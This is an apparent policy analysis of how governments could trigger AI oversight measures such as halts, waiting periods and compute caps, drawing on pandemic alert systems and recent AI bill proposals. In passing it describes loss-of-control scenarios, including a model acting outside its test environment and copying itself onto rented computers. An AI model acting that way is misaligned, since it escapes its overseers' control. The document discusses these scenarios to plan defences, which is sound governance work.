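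The panel also wants the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement. Of the proposals, this is the closest to a trigger based on a capability rather than an emergency, and it corresponds to the last of Karnofsky's candidates. But a cap requires measuring how much AI research the AI systems are doing, and the developers hold that information, so the recommendation depends on the independent testing that accompanies it.

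Bureau of AI objects that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" call for judgement rather than measurement, so whoever holds the power will have to work out under pressure what they mean. Anthropic's draft uses numbers, but they describe a harm that has not happened yet, so Commerce would still need to make a forecast and persuade a judge of it. Bureau of AI recommends that companies write down observable events that would move an incident to the next level, such as a model acting outside its test environment, and a legislature could do the same. In the Hugging Face case, such an event would have been easy to recognise, but people could have argued over whether there was a risk of $1 billion in damage.

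Anthropic's draft adapts its figures from California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they assess and manage such risks. Writing an explanation takes little work, so it makes sense to require one even if the harm is remote. Anthropic's draft instead uses its figures to decide when the government may block a model, and adds that the risk must be imminent. By the time a harm is imminent, there may be little time left to prepare a petition.

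According to Hashim, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case in court, separate from the evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to either of them. The court would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In the terms of the cost-loss rule, the judge is told to count C but not eL. A judge who had just found an imminent risk of mass death would hardly ignore that harm, but the developer's lawyers could exploit the omission. The burden of proof can also matter a great deal. If Commerce had to prove a crossing with evidence like that from the 29-novice trial, it would fail nearly two times in three with a model at twice the threshold.

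Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs legal safeguards against abuse. He said the company wanted courts to act quickly, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards, and agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also thought it was probably time to re-evaluate the risk thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and rejects the comparison with workplace and chemical hazards, because a mistake with advanced AI may be impossible to undo. He notes that even under workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has been told. He wants the government to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, through a formal procedure that the company can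 quickly challenge.

The fear of abuse has a precedent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how the US government made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Mowshowitz, citing the case of Anthropic's Fable 5, says the government's improvised use of this power permanently damaged relations with allies and American technology's reputation for reliability. He and Anthropic draw opposite conclusions from the government's existing ability to act this way. A short emergency order that lapses unless a court extends it would partly address both concerns, because the government could act on evidence that falls short of proof but would have to produce better evidence within days.

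The proposals also differ on how many bodies may act. Anthropic's draft bars every other federal agency or official from suspending a model, and Hashim reports that its wording would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. Cimino has since said that states should keep a role in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. The SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections, and a sponsor calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

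Suppose a federal and a state authority each miss 20 per cent of real emergencies and order a needless shutdown in 5 per cent of the cases they examine. If either can act alone and their errors are independent, both would miss only 4 per cent of emergencies, but needless shutdowns would rise to almost 10 per cent of cases. In practice, their errors would overlap because both would rely on the same few evaluators, so a second authority would probably add less protection than this. It would add the most where the first had a reason to hold back that the second did not share, for example if the federal government depended on the model for its own military work.

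## Tying responses to alert levels: the record from pandemics

One proposal for American AI oversight would create a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. Governments have already used similar scales in two pandemics. An alert level combines many indicators, such as case counts, hospital admissions and the speed of spread, into one public signal with duties attached. Hospitals, ministries and companies can then plan for each level in advance instead of each interpreting the raw data during a crisis. But a single level necessarily omits some information, and the one used in 2009 didn't reflect how dangerous the disease was.

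### The 2009 influenza pandemic

The World Health Organization (WHO) first published planning guidance for influenza pandemics in 1999, and by 2009 it used a six-phase scale. Phase 5 meant that a new virus was spreading between people in at least two countries in one WHO region. Phase 6 meant that it had also become established in a second region. These definitions did not include severity, so a mild virus could reach Phase 6 as easily as a lethal one.

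On 23 April 2009, laboratories confirmed that the same new strain of H1N1 influenza had infected people in Mexico and California. WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared Phase 4 on 27 April, Phase 5 on 29 April and Phase 6 on 11 June. By then there were nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, according to UN News' *Ban stresses preparedness as UN declares global flu pandemic* (2009). When she announced Phase 6, Chan described the pandemic as moderate and said most patients recovered quickly, often without treatment. The UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, called the new phase "a formal statement about the geographic spread of disease".

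In several European countries, a WHO declaration of a pandemic committed the government to buying vaccine. *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), a report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, describes "sleeping contracts" with drug companies that would take effect upon the declaration.

Tying the contracts to spread made sense because vaccines take so long to make. The first became available in late September, 20 weeks after scientists isolated the virus. According to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the report of an independent committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, severity was still very uncertain well after countries would have needed to place their orders. Early figures were also hard to interpret. Mexico at first admitted every known case to hospital to control the spread, which raised its hospitalisation rate,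 while countries with few beds reported low rates. In a study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill, and 41 per cent of those 58 died. This alarmed experts, but it was weak evidence about the risk to the many people who caught the virus and never went to hospital.

The contracts worked less well when later evidence came in. Britain ordered 132 million doses, about two for each person, from Baxter and GlaxoSmithKline. One dose then proved enough in most cases, and the disease was milder than planners had feared. Williams reports in the magazine Public Finance that a break clause let the government reduce its order from Baxter, but the GlaxoSmithKline contract had none, so taxpayers bought more doses than the country needed. Deirdre Hine, who led the independent review of the British response, recommended that future agreements leave the final quantity flexible. For example,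 a contract could tie the start of production to the disease's spread and the quantity bought to its severity.

### The dispute over the definition

Phase 6 was worth so much money to vaccine makers that critics asked whether WHO had moved the threshold to help them. Until 4 May 2009, a WHO web page described influenza pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The new version said they could be mild or severe. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German epidemiologist and former member of the Parliamentary Assembly, argued that WHO could declare a pandemic only because it had lowered the threshold. Flynn concluded that WHO had dropped severity as a criterion, and thought it highly inappropriate to change the description as a pandemic approached, even if WHO had not meant to speed up the declaration. WHO maintained that its basic definition had never changed.

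WHO's review committee largely agreed with WHO about the definition of a pandemic. The official definition had depended only on spread, and the deleted words referred to a scenario involving H5N1 bird flu, a much deadlier virus that had dominated pandemic planning for years. The committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. It also found that WHO had waited to declare Phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable.

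But the committee held WHO partly responsible for the suspicion. WHO had changed its web pages without notice or explanation. It had also kept secret the names of the experts on the Emergency Committee, which advised Chan on the phases, until the pandemic ended in August 2010. It then disclosed that five members and an adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest. WHO had judged none of these serious enough to exclude anyone, but outsiders had no way to check that for more than a year.

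A declaration that moves large sums of money is likely to attract accusations of bias even if it is correct. If an AI evaluator's finding stopped a product launch, the developer would probably question the evaluator's motives, and investors might suspect it of favouring a rival. The evaluator could defend its finding more easily if it had published its definitions, its members' names and their financial interests before the test.

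### One level for the whole world

WHO had meant its pandemic phases mainly for planning, but many countries used them to start their responses. A WHO review of 119 national plans found that 68 per cent were built around the phases, while only about half the countries had identified their own triggers. As a result, some countries complained that a phase change came too late and others that it came too early. Some began to act before they had any cases.

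Under British plans, the government's crisis committee would meet once WHO declared Phase 4. According to the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the government office that coordinates emergency planning, officials decided that the news from Mexico was worrying enough for the committee to meet on 26 April, a day before the declaration. A sensible system would allow officials this discretion to act before a trigger. Ending measures was harder. The Health Protection Agency found that nobody in Britain had developed triggers for doing so, or for adjusting measures to the severity of the disease.

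WHO also had trouble deciding when to lower the alert. It kept Phase 6 in force until 10 August 2010, months after critics began asking why the highest alert still applied to a moderate disease. Pandemic viruses usually turn into seasonal ones, which also spread around the world, so a measure of spread gives no clear end point. In 2014 Fineberg cited estimates of 105,700 to 395,600 deaths, according to *Fineberg*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. That toll is similar to that of a relatively mild flu season, but the victims were younger, so the pandemic took more years of life.

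The review committee called WHO's six-phase structure "needlessly complex" because it had more stages than distinct responses. A stage that changes nobody's duties still adds a threshold for people to argue about. The committee suggested three phases (baseline, alert and pandemic) and a separate measure of severity, based on several indicators and reported with its uncertainty. In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition). It also separated the global phases from national action and encouraged countries to base their measures on their own risk assessments.

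An AI hazard scale could have the same defect as the 2009 phases if it measured how many developers had a capability but not how much harm it could do. The number of developers is easier to establish early on, so it may be a good basis for starting preparations, but it is a much weaker basis for imposing the most expensive response.

### Germany's emergency brake

In 2021 Germany tied restrictions to local infection rates. On 3 March, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of the 16 states agreed to reopen the country in stages, with an "emergency brake". The earlier restrictions would return in any state or district where the seven-day total of new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row. The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, published the figures every day, so there was little room to dispute whether an area had crossed the threshold.

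The agreement had no legal force of its own, so each state had to write it into its regulations. Brandenburg at first set its brake at 200. North Rhine-Westphalia let districts above 100 keep their shops open to customers who had tested negative. If infections double every three weeks, raising the threshold from 100 to 200 delays the response by three weeks, by which time twice as many people are catching the virus.

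The states had arguments for what they did, since tests might make shopping safer and a lockdown had already kept many businesses closed for months. But a state that closed its shops bore most of the economic cost itself, while some of the benefit went to neighbouring states.

Parliament then took the decision away from the states. On 21 April the Bundestag, the lower house, passed a federal emergency brake, as Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *The Summary Proceedings before the Federal Constitutional Court* recounts. If a district was above 100 for three days in a row, restrictions took effect there two days later. They included limits on private meetings and, as Morrison Foerster's *‘Situation of Extreme Danger’* notes, a 10 p.m. curfew backed by penalties. Schools had to stop teaching in person above 165. State governments could not block any of these measures. The restrictions ended only after five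 working days in a row below the threshold. Because they took longer to lift than to impose, a district near 100 did not have to change its rules every few days.

Turning the political agreement into a binding law took seven weeks, during which the national infection rate rose from about 65 to about 165. Most districts were already above 100 when the law took effect, so restrictions began there almost at once. The leaders had agreed on the threshold in advance, but while infections were rising they still had to settle who could enforce it.

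### Whether the brake worked

The national infection rate peaked at about 169 on 26 April, within days of the law taking effect, and had fallen below 10 by the end of June. The law can't explain the turning point, because most people counted on 26 April had caught the virus before the restrictions began. Statisticians at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich found no direct connection between the federal brake and the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Vaccination, warmer weather, earlier state restrictions and people's own caution could all have contributed to the fall.

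Comparing each district before and after it crossed the threshold would not be enough to measure the federal law's effect. A district crosses 100 when its infections are unusually high, and some of these peaks would have passed without any new rule. The law may have made infections fall faster, but by how much is uncertain. There is better evidence that it changed states' compliance, because they could no longer choose a higher threshold or add their own exceptions.

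The strict formula also had disadvantages. In a district of 50,000 people, a rate of 100 is only 50 infections in a week. Suppose the district has 35 infections, a rate of 70, and a factory outbreak adds 20 more. The rate rises to 110. If it stays there, the whole district gets a curfew, even if health officials have traced and isolated every worker. The rate also depends on how many people take tests, just as a count of AI incidents depends on how hard companies look for them.

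Opponents of the curfew went to court immediately. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group, filed an urgent application on 24 April. On 5 May the Federal Constitutional Court refused to suspend the curfews while it considered the case, and on 19 November it upheld them along with the contact limits. Its order, *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), held that pandemic restrictions must meet the ordinary constitutional standards in every respect. The Court also upheld the school closures, judging them on what was known in April 2021, according to a court statement reproduced by LabourNet (2021). The rulings therefore establish that the law was a permissible response to the evidence at the time, but not how well it worked.

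The final ruling came nearly five months after the restrictions ended. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the court would instead rule first. The German approach allowed a fast response, but anyone whose rights the law had wrongly restricted would have had to wait months for a final answer.

The federal brake expired on 30 June 2021. According to Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Final Decisions on the Federal Emergency Brake*, a fourth wave had pushed some regions above 1,000 infections per 100,000 people, ten times the old threshold, by the time the Court published its decision on 30 November. A new government had not yet taken office, and politicians were reluctant to order another national lockdown. Vaccines had weakened the link between infections and serious illness, so a threshold of 100 no longer indicated as much serious illness as it had in the spring. In November, federal and state leaders agreed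 on new thresholds based on hospital admissions. The expiry date had prevented an outdated trigger from firing, but nothing required the government to have a replacement ready before the next wave.

### British and New Zealand levels

Britain announced its five COVID-19 alert levels in May 2020. Level 1 meant the virus was not known to be present in the country, and Level 5 meant there was a material risk of it overwhelming the health service. The Joint Biosecurity Centre, a new government body, analysed the data and advised the chief medical officers of the four UK nations, who then advised ministers. According to the Institute for Government's *Joint Biosecurity Centre*, the body was modelled on the centre that sets Britain's terrorism threat levels, which inform security decisions without dictating them.

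The original plan linked the levels more closely to restrictions. According to the Border Telegraph, the government would gradually ease restrictions at level 3 and need few or none at level 2. But England began to ease its lockdown on 13 May 2020, while still at level 4, and the level did not fall to 3 until 19 June. By December 2021, the BBC's *Covid* described the system as separate from any government decision on restrictions. The scale now only described the epidemic, and people could not tell from the level which rules applied. For part of the pandemic, a second scale of local tiers set those rules in England.

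The UK's COVID-19 alert level and the restrictions in England sometimes changed together. On 4 January 2021 the chief medical officers recommended moving to level 5 (Department of Health and Social Care, *COVID-19 alert level*, 2021), and the prime minister announced a new lockdown in England that evening. Both decisions were based on the same hospital figures, so the timing does not show that the level caused the lockdown. The level fell to 4 on 25 February, but most lockdown rules remained in place.

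New Zealand introduced a four-level system on 21 March 2020 and moved to Level 2 the same day, according to the McGuinness Institute (2023). It reached Level 4, a full lockdown, four days later. Each level had its own restrictions and included all those of the levels below it. The New Zealand Ministry of Health said the levels "specify the public health and social measures" to be taken, which set the system apart from Britain's. Different parts of the country could be at different levels, which avoided the 2009 problem of applying one phase everywhere.

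New Zealand's government chose the alert level using short descriptions of the risk rather than a set number of cases. At Level 1, for example, there could be sporadic imported cases and isolated local transmission. Ministers could therefore decide which level to declare, but they had given up much of their discretion over the response. This allowed them to put the whole country into Level 4 within hours of finding a single community case in August 2021, and people already knew roughly what they had to do.

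Even in New Zealand, the meaning of the alert levels changed. The published table allowed the government to update the measures as it learned more about the virus and what worked. When Auckland came out of Level 3 in August 2020, ministers thought Level 2 was too loose for the city and created an intermediate "Level 2.5". Such changes may improve the response, but each one makes the level a less reliable guide to what will happen. In December 2021 the government replaced the whole system with one suited to a largely vaccinated population.

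The systems differ in how much they leave to be decided at the time:

| System | What changes the level or starts the response | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| WHO phases, 2009 | WHO's Director-General, judging geographic spread | Whatever each country has attached to the phase, including vaccine contracts |
| British alert levels | Medical advice that ministers accept | A public warning, with separate decisions on restrictions |
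| New Zealand alert levels | Ministers, using a written description of the risk | The restrictions listed for that level |
| German federal brake | The district's published infection rate | The restrictions set out in the law |

New Zealand had far fewer deaths per person than Britain in the first two years of the Covid-19 pandemic, but this is weak evidence that its alert system worked. New Zealand is remote, closed its borders early and had few infections when it first locked down. Even if Britain had adopted the same alert system in March 2020, it would still have had thousands of infections to deal with.

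The British arrangement also had the advantage that medical officers could raise the alert level without closing any businesses, so they had less reason to withhold a warning for fear of its consequences. An AI evaluator could similarly publish a hazard level that did not automatically halt a model. But ministers or company executives could then fail to act on a clear warning. As a compromise, a higher level could automatically start a minor measure, such as more testing, and require a published decision within a few days on anything more disruptive.

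### The "pandemic emergency" tier

The International Health Regulations, the main international law on outbreaks, bind 196 states. Since 2007 they have allowed WHO's Director-General to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". WHO declared one, then its highest formal alarm, for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. Many governments took strong measures only in March, after WHO had called the outbreak a pandemic, a term that had no legal effect under the Regulations.

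Amendments that WHO's member states adopted in 2024 added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". They came into force on 19 September 2025, as Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005)*, records. The Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency only if an outbreak of a communicable disease meets four conditions:

- it has spread widely across several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
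- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, coordinated international action across governments and societies.

These conditions fix the main defect of Phase 6, because a virus that spreads everywhere but makes few people seriously ill would probably not meet them. Requiring several conditions at once can delay a trigger, as it did for the World Bank's pandemic insurance. The words "high risk" make such a delay less likely because they let WHO act on a forecast, before hospitals are full. But the Regulations do not say how high the risk must be, which leaves a good deal to judgement.

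The declaration obliges states to do very little. The Director-General can issue recommendations, but these are non-binding under the Regulations, and WHO cannot order a lockdown, a border closure or a vaccination programme. States undertake to assist one another and support WHO's response, but only as far as their own laws and resources allow. Their firmer duties apply whether or not there is an emergency. They must maintain the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks and, under the amendments, designate a national authority for the Regulations, according to the Pacific news agency PINA. Because the declaration itself requires so little, the new tier is much closer to Britain's alert levels than to New Zealand's.

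Even the binding duties are hard to enforce. The Regulations already required any country that restricted travel or trade well beyond WHO's advice to inform WHO and give its reasons. In 2009 WHO advised countries to keep their borders open. Of 56 countries that answered a later survey, two had refused entry to people from affected countries and six had restricted imports of animals or goods. WHO's review committee found that apparently no country with such restrictions had reported them unprompted. Several gave their reasons when WHO asked, and none faced a penalty, because the Regulations contain none. The committee considered the lack of penalties the Regulations' most important structural weakness, and the amendments did not add any.

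Governments can still attach stronger consequences to the new tier through their own laws and contracts, as they did with Phase 6. For example, a country could release emergency funds or activate a vaccine order when WHO declares a pandemic emergency. WHO's declaration would then again have financial consequences that WHO had not chosen, and the country would need its own break clause in case the disease turned out to be mild.

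The amendments became binding on every state that did not reject them or enter a reservation by 19 July 2025, whereas the separate Pandemic Agreement binds only states that ratify it. Treating silence as consent brought in most of the world without nearly 200 ratifications, but it also let any government that objected opt out easily. Burci notes that the United States had started the amendment process. According to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, the United States and a few other countries later rejected the amendments, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty.

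## Responses that AI triggers could start

In 2009 a WHO declaration could start vaccine orders because governments had already signed contracts with manufacturers. An AI trigger also needs someone who can carry out the response on the day it fires. The preparation needed depends on the response, which could range from publishing a few figures to stopping development.

### Five responses

The times in this table are rough judgements, and they assume that everything in the fourth column is already in place.

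| Response | Who acts | How fast | What has to exist beforehand | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer, with an auditor | Days | Records of what the developer's computers do | The developer stops publishing, but can't take back what is out |
| Stronger security | The developer | Days to restrict access, months to build new facilities | Secure computing clusters and people to run them | The developer relaxes access, but can't recover stolen weights |
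| Limits on release | The developer or a government | Hours, if the model runs on the developer's own servers | A legal power and a way to tell users apart | Users get access back |
| Limits on use in AI research | The developer, with inspectors | Days | Records of which model does which work | On a fixed date, or when an assessor clears the model |
| A halt | The developer or governments | Days for one country, probably years for a new treaty | Inspectors, monitored data centres and tracked chips | In stages, at agreed milestones |

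Disclosure is the mildest response, and the others depend on it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its processors, sort the jobs into categories and publish each category's share of computing, which an independent auditor would check. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing to make models more capable, 19 per cent to serve customers and 4 per cent for research that doesn't add to capabilities. Sorting is the difficult part, because their definition of capabilities work includes safety research that also makes models more capable, and they admit many edge cases. A company that began logging only when a trigger fired would have no earlier figures for comparison.

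Security takes longer to improve. Parekh reports in *AI* (2026), a newsletter post, that Anthropic has moved its most sensitive models to restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which is more work than any company could do in the week after a bad test result.

A developer that hosts its own model can limit its release quickly. The 18-day shutdown of June 2026 appears to have begun with such a limit. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. When an order doesn't specify the danger, the company can't tell what to fix, and the order has no obvious end. Anthropic's own pause on general releases, announced in November,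 lasts until its filters against misuse improve, although Anthropic decides when they have improved enough.

Limits on release do not affect a model that the developer keeps in-house and uses to help build its successor. To control such a model, a government would have to restrict how the developer uses it or stop development altogether.

According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the US government could order a domestic halt almost at once. For example, it could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Any training run would then break the rule, so inspectors would not need to judge what a run was for.

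An international halt needs far more. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026) bans training runs above a compute threshold, moves all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and tracks chip production to ensure that new chips go there too. It also restricts research that would undermine the ban, such as work on spreading a training run across many sites. People could still run existing models. But if a catastrophically dangerous model already existed, inspectors would also have to monitor every small cluster able to run it. A halt is therefore much easier to enforce if it starts before anyone has built such a model.

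When a halt ends, AI progress could be faster than before unless the restart is limited. If a developer halts for a year while its computing capacity keeps doubling every six months, it restarts with four times as much. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) regards halting and then resuming from a worse position as a blunder, and prefers a speed that governments can adjust.

### Preparing for many scenarios

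Governments can't prepare every response for every scenario, and they have often prepared for the wrong one. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate a virus that spreads from people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) concludes from cases like this that even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as written. It therefore recommends that states build the capacities that would help in many scenarios, along with cheap protection against the worst.

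The paper borrows its method from defence and disaster planning. It considers four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each, it defines three yes-or-no properties, such as whether someone intends the harm, and seeks scenarios that cover all eight combinations. This guards against a lopsided list, such as the 15 scenarios that American disaster planners once used, 12 of which were about terrorism.

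Raters then judge whether each government capability would help in each scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. If a model copied itself onto rented computers, for instance, someone would have to detect it, some agency would have to take charge, and that agency would need the legal power to make the computers' owner shut them down. A government can check today whether it has these capabilities, without estimating how likely the scenario is.

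The team listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice. It judged that governments would generally need to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail. If a government had an independent 95 per cent chance of having each of those 12 ready, it would have only a 54 per cent chance of having them all ready.

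These ratings are the team's guesses about measures that no state has tried, and Mengesha and colleagues treat the rankings as tentative. Their easiest recommendations to carry out don't depend much on the ratings. A government could name a lead agency for each type of crisis now, and check that the agency knows whom to call at the AI companies and cloud providers.

The method identifies what to prepare but not when to use it, and Mengesha and colleagues say they left out triggers deliberately. The method complements triggers because preparation shortens the response time in the lead-time formula.

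### The gap between companies

Another weakness of company triggers is that each one starts measures only at the company that wrote it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, March 2026) points out that the companies have no shared vocabulary for a crisis that crosses several kinds of risk and no agreed way to escalate one. The companies also don't know what the others would do once their own triggers fired. If a model copied itself out of one company's systems but failed to improve itself, it would be unclear which hazard category this belonged to, let alone whether a rival should stop using a similar model.

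Not knowing where the danger begins makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg in which players together had to contribute enough money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When nobody knew exactly how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even though all the players would have been better off cooperating. Each expected the others to give too little, which made giving pointless.

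Mengesha proposes a public registry of if-then plans. A public authority would write a set of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then compare the plans. It might find that two developers rely on the same cloud provider to cut off a runaway model within an hour, while the provider plans to wait for a court order. Only the authority and the organisations involved would need to see the details.

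Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out. One suggested remedy is a bond that a company forfeits if its trigger fires and it fails to act, which would change the incentives that make such promises hard to believe. The registry wouldn't need every country to join, because even two companies can respond better if they know each other's plans.

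Some coordination between companies already exists, but it loosens safeguards instead of tightening them. Anthropic has said that it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Mengesha notes that such a condition takes rivals into account only to relax a commitment.

### Amodei's two triggers

By the summer of 2026, many people at AI companies wanted the whole industry to slow down. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Leicht observed in November that there was still no agreement on what pacing would mean in practice, which let opponents attack proposals that nobody had made.

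In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law. Two are triggers, and three concern oversight: risk assessments before training and internal use, mandatory testing, and outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees.

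One trigger would block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set capability level without matching improvements in safety and security. This is a legally binding if-then commitment, and the block would last until the developer shows that the safeguards are good enough.

The other response is a waiting period. After finishing a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The limit applies without a finding that the model is dangerous and ends automatically, so the developer has less to gain by disputing a test result.

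Simple arithmetic shows how much time a wait buys. Suppose a successor takes six months of research at the present speed, and the new model doubles that speed. Without a wait, the successor is ready in three months. With a two-month wait, the developer does two months of the work at the old speed and the remaining four months' worth in two, so the successor takes four months. A wait of two months has delayed it by only one. If w is the waiting period and s is the factor by which the new model speeds up research, the delay is

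w × (1 − 1/s),

as long as the wait ends before the successor is finished. With s = 10, a two-month wait causes a delay of 1.8 months. The rule therefore has little effect while models help only a little with research, and more as they take over the work. The delays also add up over successive models.

The words "significantly greater" leave a loophole. Suppose the law counts a model as significantly better if it scores 10 per cent above its predecessor. A developer could build five successive models, each 8 per cent better than the last, and finish 47 per cent ahead without waiting. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period would mostly close the loophole, because the second model would already be nearly 17 per cent ahead.

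Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, and has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that 14 days is far less than Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei has said the company may lengthen the wait. According to Parekh, Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them at any time.

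### Limits that apply now

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, would prefer to start with limits that apply before a dangerous model appears. In August, Lifland and colleagues listed four options. The first is the temporary halt described above. Another sets minimum shares of computing, for example 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities. Companies would have to publish nearly all the results from the safety share, so that auditors wouldn't have to argue over what counts as safety research. A company that used this share to make its models more capable would be giving the results to its rivals.

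The third option is a waiting period like Amodei's, but longer. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. To enforce this, an inspector needs to know only when the model finished training, not how capable it is.

The last option comes closest to a trigger based on danger itself. Outside assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and each company would have to keep that risk below a limit such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best regime if it could be run well, but doubt that assessors are ready. That limit is also less strict than it sounds, because a company that stayed exactly at it for a year would create a risk of about 11 per cent, and three such companies would create a combined risk of about 30 per cent.

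In November, Larsen and Dean also proposed capping the share of computing that a company uses for capabilities, with 15 per cent as their main example. The next table gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what the measures would achieve.

| Measure | Assumptions | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
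| 14-day wait | Applies throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until nearly all office work is |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months until AI research is fully automated, and 3.5 to 5 months until nearly all office work is |
| 15 per cent cap on capabilities computing | Starts in January 2027 | About a year until the "intelligence explosion" |

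Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the assumptions behind the 60 to 90-day estimate generous. No such law could be in force by January, and Amodei's version covers only markedly stronger models. The waiting-period figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low. Larsen and Dean call their own figure rough. It also measures the delay to a different event, so the table can't show exactly how many times more effective a cap would be. All the estimates come from one group that already favoured caps. Even so, the gap between two months and a year is large enough that the cap would probably cause more delay.

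A cap set as a share of a company's computing loosens as the company buys more chips. If the company in Larsen and Dean's example cut its capabilities work from 64 per cent of its computing to 15 per cent, that work would lose about three quarters of its computing. If the company's total computing then doubled every six months, capabilities work would be back to its original amount in a little over a year. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a limit of 10 per cent of what a company was spending on computing at the end of 2026. That limit would hold for longer because it would loosen only as chips became cheaper or research methods improved.

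A cap that starts on a fixed date could become part of a trigger, though it isn't one by itself. A law might set the cap at 30 per cent and lower it to 15 when independent test results reached a given level. By then, companies would have the logs and the auditors would have had practice.

### Whether safety judgements can carry a trigger

Westover mainly criticizes rules that require a developer to argue convincingly that a model is safe, and to stop if auditors are not convinced. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors will have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, but he also lists the opposite risk, that such a rule could stop development for too long. If no argument is compelling, the outcome would depend mainly on the auditor,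 since a strict one would reject every advanced model and a lenient one would pass them all.

Westover argues that even a perfect test of whether a model is safe to deploy would leave other dangers. A developer could pass every test and still have its research stolen by someone less careful. Blocking deployment may also come too late, like planning to brake near the edge of a cliff without knowing how well the brakes work. A developer that expects a bad result to stop it also has a reason to avoid the most revealing tests.

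The main argument for waiting is that a blanket limit slows harmless and useful work along with the dangerous kind. Society loses the benefits of that work for as long as the limit lasts, whether or not the danger ever comes. Amodei rejects a halt partly because AI could advance medicine and reduce poverty, and partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A later pause would also give safety researchers more capable models to study and work with.

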